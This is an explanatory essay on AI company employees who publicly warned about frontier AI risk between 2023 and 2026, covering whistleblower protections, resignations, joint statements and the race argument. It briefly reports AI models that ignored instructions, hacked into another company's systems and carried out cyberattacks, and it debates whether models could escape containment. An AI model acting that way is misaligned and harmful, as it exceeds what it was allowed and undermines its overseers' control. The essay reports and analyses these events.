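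A package of House bills would replace state laws on frontier AI safety in California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to one sponsor's office, cited in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Employees could gain or lose protection, depending on which bills pass together.

No AI company employee appears to have publicly invoked the protections of SB 53 or the European directive. This is weak evidence about whether the protections work, since the laws are new, people who report in confidence do not announce it, and a company that fears a lawsuit may choose not to retaliate. California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of employees' reports in 2027, which should give the first count.

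### What companies say about their own risks

Staff have less to reveal if their employer already discusses the dangers openly. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether large companies do this. They collected 539 annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model searched these for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked every result.

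Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Saeri and colleagues estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. They invited 173 companies to correct mistakes or send missing documents, and 16 replied.

The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many of these companies use AI without building it and wouldn't be expected to discuss extinction in their annual reports. The results are more informative for companies that develop general-purpose AI, of which 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, or AI with the wrong goals. Across the whole sample, almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to race ahead at the expense of safety, two risks that experts in the same group's earlier survey had ranked among the most severe.

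A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues also sampled only companies listed on a stock exchange, which left out several of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed at the time, and the heads of both have talked publicly about extinction. The lack of warnings in corporate documents is therefore not a good measure of what frontier AI companies admit.

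Mandatory reporting might change how companies behave as well as what they disclose. Saeri and colleagues cite the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them publish the figures. Mandatory reporting could also make it easier for AI staff to raise concerns. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for a materially false statement about its compliance. If a company has to describe its safeguards in public, an employee who knows that the description is false can report a broken law without having to prove that a catastrophe is coming.

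## AI company staff who spoke out, 2023 to 2026

Most of the AI insiders whose warnings have reached the public since 2023 gave interviews, signed open letters, or resigned and posted their reasons online, rather than using official reporting channels. Only the atomic scientists after 1945 warned about their own work on a similar scale.

### From Hinton to the resignations of 2024

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton had thought general AI, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, was decades away, but changed his mind. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Granovetter expected people with secure jobs to join collective action sooner than others, and Hinton, who was 75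 and famous, had about as little to lose as anyone in the field.

Later that month the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The signatories put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not describe how it might happen or ask anyone to stop anything. According to Undark, they also included people who were not insiders, such as a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice.

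In 2024 the warnings came mostly from people leaving OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had led a team looking for ways to control AI more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By late August at least eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

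Not all of these departures were warnings. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build general AI safely. Leike and Schulman both stayed in the field. Leike went to Anthropic, and Schulman is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company.

Staff who left later also had mixed motives. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, called the race for general AI a risky gamble in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. Days later, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted "killer drones," NDTV reports. All four resigned on principle, but Hitzig and Turner were not warning of extinction.

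### The statement of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another company's computer systems. Days later, on 28 July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) gave the first day's count in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The count had reached 1,171 by 29 July and nearly 1,400 by September, according to KEYT.

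The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," in which AI does the research that produces the next AI. They argued that the companies might be close to automating this research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

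The signatories wanted the means to slow down later if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Paul Berg's far smaller group made a much more specific commitment in 1974, when it named two kinds of experiment and stopped doing them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, as did four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic publicly supported it the day it appeared, as Metz and Ghaffary described in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Stan reports that OpenAI endorsed it too. Employees of either company therefore risked very little by signing.

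Seventy-six signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approach of self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Schulman wrote that he had signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge," meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A worried engineer can learn from an anonymous survey that many colleagues are worried too, but from a list of names she can also learn which ones are willing to say so.

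### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any person.

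Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed nobody else would act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his whole thread in Turkish. In it he calls the reasoning at Anthropic an arrogant gamble that no private company should be able to start from its internal chat. He was hopeful about an agreement among American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

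A former Anthropic employee interviewed in Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue human interests reliably, publicly agreed with him. In a reply quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years.

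Leike and others had given similar warnings, but people still working at the company had not confirmed them so openly. Joe Benton also vouched for Coxon's account. He had left Anthropic about two weeks earlier, as he explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), though Lichtenberg counts him among its researchers. He wrote that many former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building.

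### The warnings of autumn 2026

In an essay published the following weekend, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw them for 12 launches. He announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted companies to run their laboratories more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one human error cannot cause a disaster, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).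 OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes Robinson calling his own resignation "something of a cliché." That would have been odd for an insider to write in 2000, when reporters treated Bill Joy's warning as a rarity.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped create modern AI, went further than any company employee had by urging staff who put safety first to quit the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that for years, until ChatGPT changed his mind, he had played down the danger because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he runs that develops safer AI, and told readers that it lacked "people like you."

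If the most worried researchers follow his advice and leave, the companies lose the people most likely to object from within, a drawback Hirschman would have recognised. Bengio acknowledged that staying gives researchers far more information and resources than outsiders have. Marks stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely, while Benton moved to METR to work on outside checks of the companies.

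On 24 November, a further report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report shows a serious dispute, but its unnamed sources cannot establish how many employees held these views.

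### Whether executives hide their fear

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. This is one man's account, though he had worked at two of the companies.

The public record fits it only partly. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and that Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." Few executives in any industry have spoken so bluntly about their own product. Bengio also reported that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council that September.

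Amodei's essay is milder than Hubinger's post. It lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks and economic disruption and calls the risks "serious," whereas Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. Amodei may have been hiding a stronger view, or he may simply write cautiously, as climate scientists do even though they have no shareholders to reassure. Investigators would need his private messages, or his anonymous answer to the same question, to know which.

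Several staff made nearly the opposite complaint to Axios, saying that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Coxon and these employees may have had different executives in mind, or some executives may hide their fear from their own staff as well as from the press.

Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The best reason to believe him is that senior researchers see results from the newest models and have watched many earlier forecasts fail. But he works at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its leaders may be unusually worried. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff took the stakes less seriously.

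Senior people may also be easier to hear. A hypothetical company has 50 senior and 1,000 junior staff, and 40% of the seniors and 30% of the juniors are worried. Half of the worried seniors talk openly about it, but only one in 20 of the worried juniors do. A colleague would hear worry from 10 of the 50 seniors, or 20%, and from 15 of the 1,000 juniors, or 1.5%. She would conclude that senior staff were about 13 times as likely to be worried, when they were only about 1.3 times as likely. None of the surveys of AI researchers has compared junior and senior staff inside the frontier companies.

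### The race argument

Marks gave two reasons why developers carry on despite the danger. One is money, and the other is a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. The second is the race argument that Ralph Merkle used against Joy. Insiders now apply it to extinction, in roughly these steps:

1. Rivals will soon build very powerful AI even if one company stops.
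2. Some developers are more careful than others, so the risk depends on who leads.
3. A careful company can influence the outcome only while its models are among the best.
4. The careful company should therefore keep building, although its own work is dangerous.

NDTV describes two other reasons people give for building advanced AI. Some expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, and others think nobody can learn to make it safe without building it. Amodei has made versions of both arguments. In September he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by how they train and test it.

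A little arithmetic shows when the race argument works. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a careless rival leads, and c the lower chance if the careful company leads. Let q be the chance that the careful company takes the lead by staying in the race, and a the extra risk it creates by making everyone hurry. Staying in reduces the total risk only if

q × (r − c) > a

Suppose r is 20%, c is 10% and q is 40%, so the left side is four percentage points. If the company's presence adds two points of risk by speeding up the race, the total risk is 18%, compared with 20% if it withdraws, so it should stay. If its presence adds five points, the total is 21% and it should leave. All these numbers are guesses, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to guess a low value for a.

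The race argument is weaker when several companies use it, because if three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. It also justifies only a refusal to stop alone. If all the companies could slow down together and cut the risk to 5%, each should prefer that to 18% or 20%. Someone who sincerely accepts the argument therefore has a strong reason to campaign for an agreement, as the signatories did in July.

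### Testing the argument against events

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's proposal for restraint soon after he published it, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. So the claim that competitors would never consider slowing down was too strong, at least among the American companies.

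Agreeing in public is easier than showing restraint, though. By its own account, OpenAI started training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than its best public one. Benton pointed out that companies could face antitrust lawsuits if they agreed to restrain themselves together. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would need government help and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, opposed any slowdown that let China overtake the United States.

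Governments behaved more as the race argument predicts. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins," and China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Alberto thinks America would keep its lead during a slowdown because China is too far behind. But Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and America would stay ahead through such a delay only if its lead is longer than that or China also slows down.

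Fear of a rival can also continue after the threat has gone. Many physicists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb, and nearly all of them stayed after the Germans had given up. Coxon saw something similar at Anthropic, where there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China. But suspicion of rivals is sometimes correct. The Soviet Union secretly kept making germ weapons after signing a treaty against them.

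The third step of the argument assumes that a careful company stays careful while it races. There is some evidence against this. The Next Web reports that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral safety commitment in February 2026, and Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. Yet both companies paused some training after the incidents, and Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. A company can evidently pause briefly and stay in the race, but none has tried a long pause.

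Individual employees make a smaller version of the argument when they say that the company would replace anyone who resigned. This is plausible for an ordinary engineer but less so for the few specialists who train or test the most advanced models. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies listen to staff objections because they fear losing talented people who decide they are working for the "bad guys". If he is right, an employee who objects or threatens to resign has more influence than the argument implies.

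Bengio has admitted that he used to tell himself the risks were remote and that others would fix them, because this let him continue work he loved. The race argument offers the same comfort to people who also have a great deal of money at stake. It may still be correct, but researchers should check it more carefully when their salaries depend on it.

### The case that warnings are advertising

Sceptics make three accusations that need separate answers. The first, made by the law professor Ryan Calo in Undark in 2023, is that warnings of doom advertise the product. He asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork." Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere, but that status and money also shaped what they chose to warn about.

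The marketing theory fits a chief executive who predicts both a catastrophe and a cure for most diseases while preparing to sell shares, but it does not explain why a researcher would accuse his employer of gambling with people's lives weeks before its shares went on sale. It also has trouble explaining the worry AI researchers have expressed in anonymous surveys since 2016. Benton adds that Hubinger had worked on these dangers for almost a decade, since before there was money in language models. Still, a company can find its employees' sincere fears useful and choose not to discourage them.

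The second accusation is that warnings help companies that already lead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing it. A limit on progress could preserve that lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern might be genuine but asks why the industry should police itself.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic reportedly circulated strengthens this accusation. By Wiblin's account, the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only by proving to one particular court that the risk was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose the power to require safety plans or incident reports. A company that sincerely fears extinction could still want a law that leaves most decisions to itself, particularly if it considers itself more responsible than the government,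 so it makes sense to read the bills a company supports as well as its warnings.

The third accusation is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Calo argued that money and attention are finite, and that a vague promise to reduce a distant risk costs companies much less than fixing present problems. One reader replied that slowing AI development would reduce those harms too.

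The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose between 2024 and 2026 while warnings of extinction multiplied, contrary to the pattern Calo feared. Lichtenberg cites polls in which opposition to new data centres became a majority view in early 2026, months before Coxon resigned. He thinks this hostility made people more receptive to the warning. The effect may be different in parliaments, where committees have limited time, but none of these polls measured that.

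Some critics think the warnings are mistaken. Yann LeCun declined to sign a letter in which about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee AI testing. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*, he regards the recent security incidents as engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat. The signatories could accept that description, but the two sides disagree about whether engineers will keep improving containment faster than models improve at escaping. Calo's 2023 claim that there was no obvious path from existing models to one that could evade containment looks weaker after the incidents of 2026, though the models involved were still far from escaping all human control.

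Others object to the way insiders talk. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* treated Hubinger's post as closer to a threat than a warning. The comparison is unfair to Hubinger, who wants to prevent those deaths, but it helps explain why many people find his position hard to accept. They expect someone who believes his company may kill everyone to stop helping it.

### What a warning costs

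A warning is good evidence of sincere fear if people without that fear would rarely give it. They are less likely to give one that requires personal sacrifice. The warnings since 2023 have required very different degrees of sacrifice.

| Warning | What it cost |
|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Almost nothing, since leading chief executives signed too |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Almost nothing at Anthropic and OpenAI, which endorsed it |
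| Hubinger's and Marks's posts, September 2026 | Some risk to their standing at work, with no known penalty |
| Leike's resignation, 2024 | A senior job, followed by another at a rival |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | His Anthropic equity and, by his account, his career in the industry |

Suppose that half of a company's staff are worried, and that 90% of the worried and 60% of the others would sign a letter that their chief executive has also signed. A signature then raises the chance that a particular employee is worried from 50% to only 60%. If 2% of the worried and 0.1% of the others would resign, warn the public and give up their equity, an employee doing so raises that chance from 50% to about 95%.

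Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still held equity in OpenAI, which supports his sincerity, because a public demand to slow the industry down was likely to make that equity worth less.

What people give up to speak out is also a poor test because its significance depends on how rich they already are. Anthropic's share listing this autumn made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. A resignation by someone with a fortune in vested shares would be weaker evidence of belief than Coxon's was. The test is also unfair to people like Marks, who may be just as frightened but think they can do more good by staying. Above all, it measures only belief, and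 Coxon could have given up everything he owned and still been wrong about AI.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Surveys found no rise in private worry among AI researchers up to 2023, so something else must explain much of the increase in warnings. New evidence moved some prominent people. ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, and Amodei said his position hardened in 2026 because of AI's growing role in building its successors and a cyberattack by AI agents. Evidence also makes it safer to speak out. In 2023 insiders who warned of losing control of AI had to rely mostly on arguments about future systems, but by 2026 they could cite models that had ignored their instructions and broken into other companies.

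The number of signatories also grew. Thirteen people signed the employees' letter of June 2024, including four current staff who withheld their names, and more than a thousand openly signed a request two years later. The later request was milder and the bosses supported it, so this apparent warning cascade overstates how much braver staff became.

The seniority of the person who speaks out seems to matter less than the seniority of the people who respond. Coxon was a relatively junior researcher, and his post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for Sharma's. KEYT credits Hubinger's reply with drawing attention to Coxon's post. Politicians in both American parties responded within about two days, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." Lichtenberg warns against reading too much into this reach. People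 sometimes come to believe a claim, true or not, because they keep hearing it, and a post can spread because of its timing or the accounts that first share it.

Legal protection probably did the least to help staff speak out. Hinton, Leike and the 2023 signatories spoke before California's whistleblower law existed, and that law does not protect people who post their fears online. Contracts may have mattered more, since OpenAI stopped enforcing its non-disparagement clauses in 2024. The companies' own statements also gave staff some cover, because an employer that has publicly called its product a possible extinction risk would find it awkward to dismiss someone for agreeing.

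These changes happened within about three years and reinforced one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The warnings also caused some fatigue. A reporter wrote in Fortune (2026) that Coxon's post was another doomsday message that left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next."

### The people who said nothing

Counts of these warnings leave out the staff who gave none. It is unclear how many people could have signed the July statement. If the companies involved have 5,000 employees working on advanced AI, the 1,400 signatures would represent 28% of them, but if they have 20,000, the share would be 7%. Even at 28%, most of them would not have signed, though this was probably the easiest warning they will ever have a chance to give.

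Some of the others surely see little danger. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, and some put it near zero. They have less reason to post about it, and reporters have less reason to call them because a lack of alarm is not news. Others may fear extinction but have disliked the statement's wording, or have thought its request too weak because they wanted a complete halt.

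Coxon attributed his colleagues' silence to fatalism. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, he described "this atmosphere of almost resignation," in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people may stay silent even if they don't fear punishment. Better whistleblower laws would do little for them, because they already believe that speaking out would change nothing.

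Some worried people have probably also left quietly, as Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, without telling the public why.
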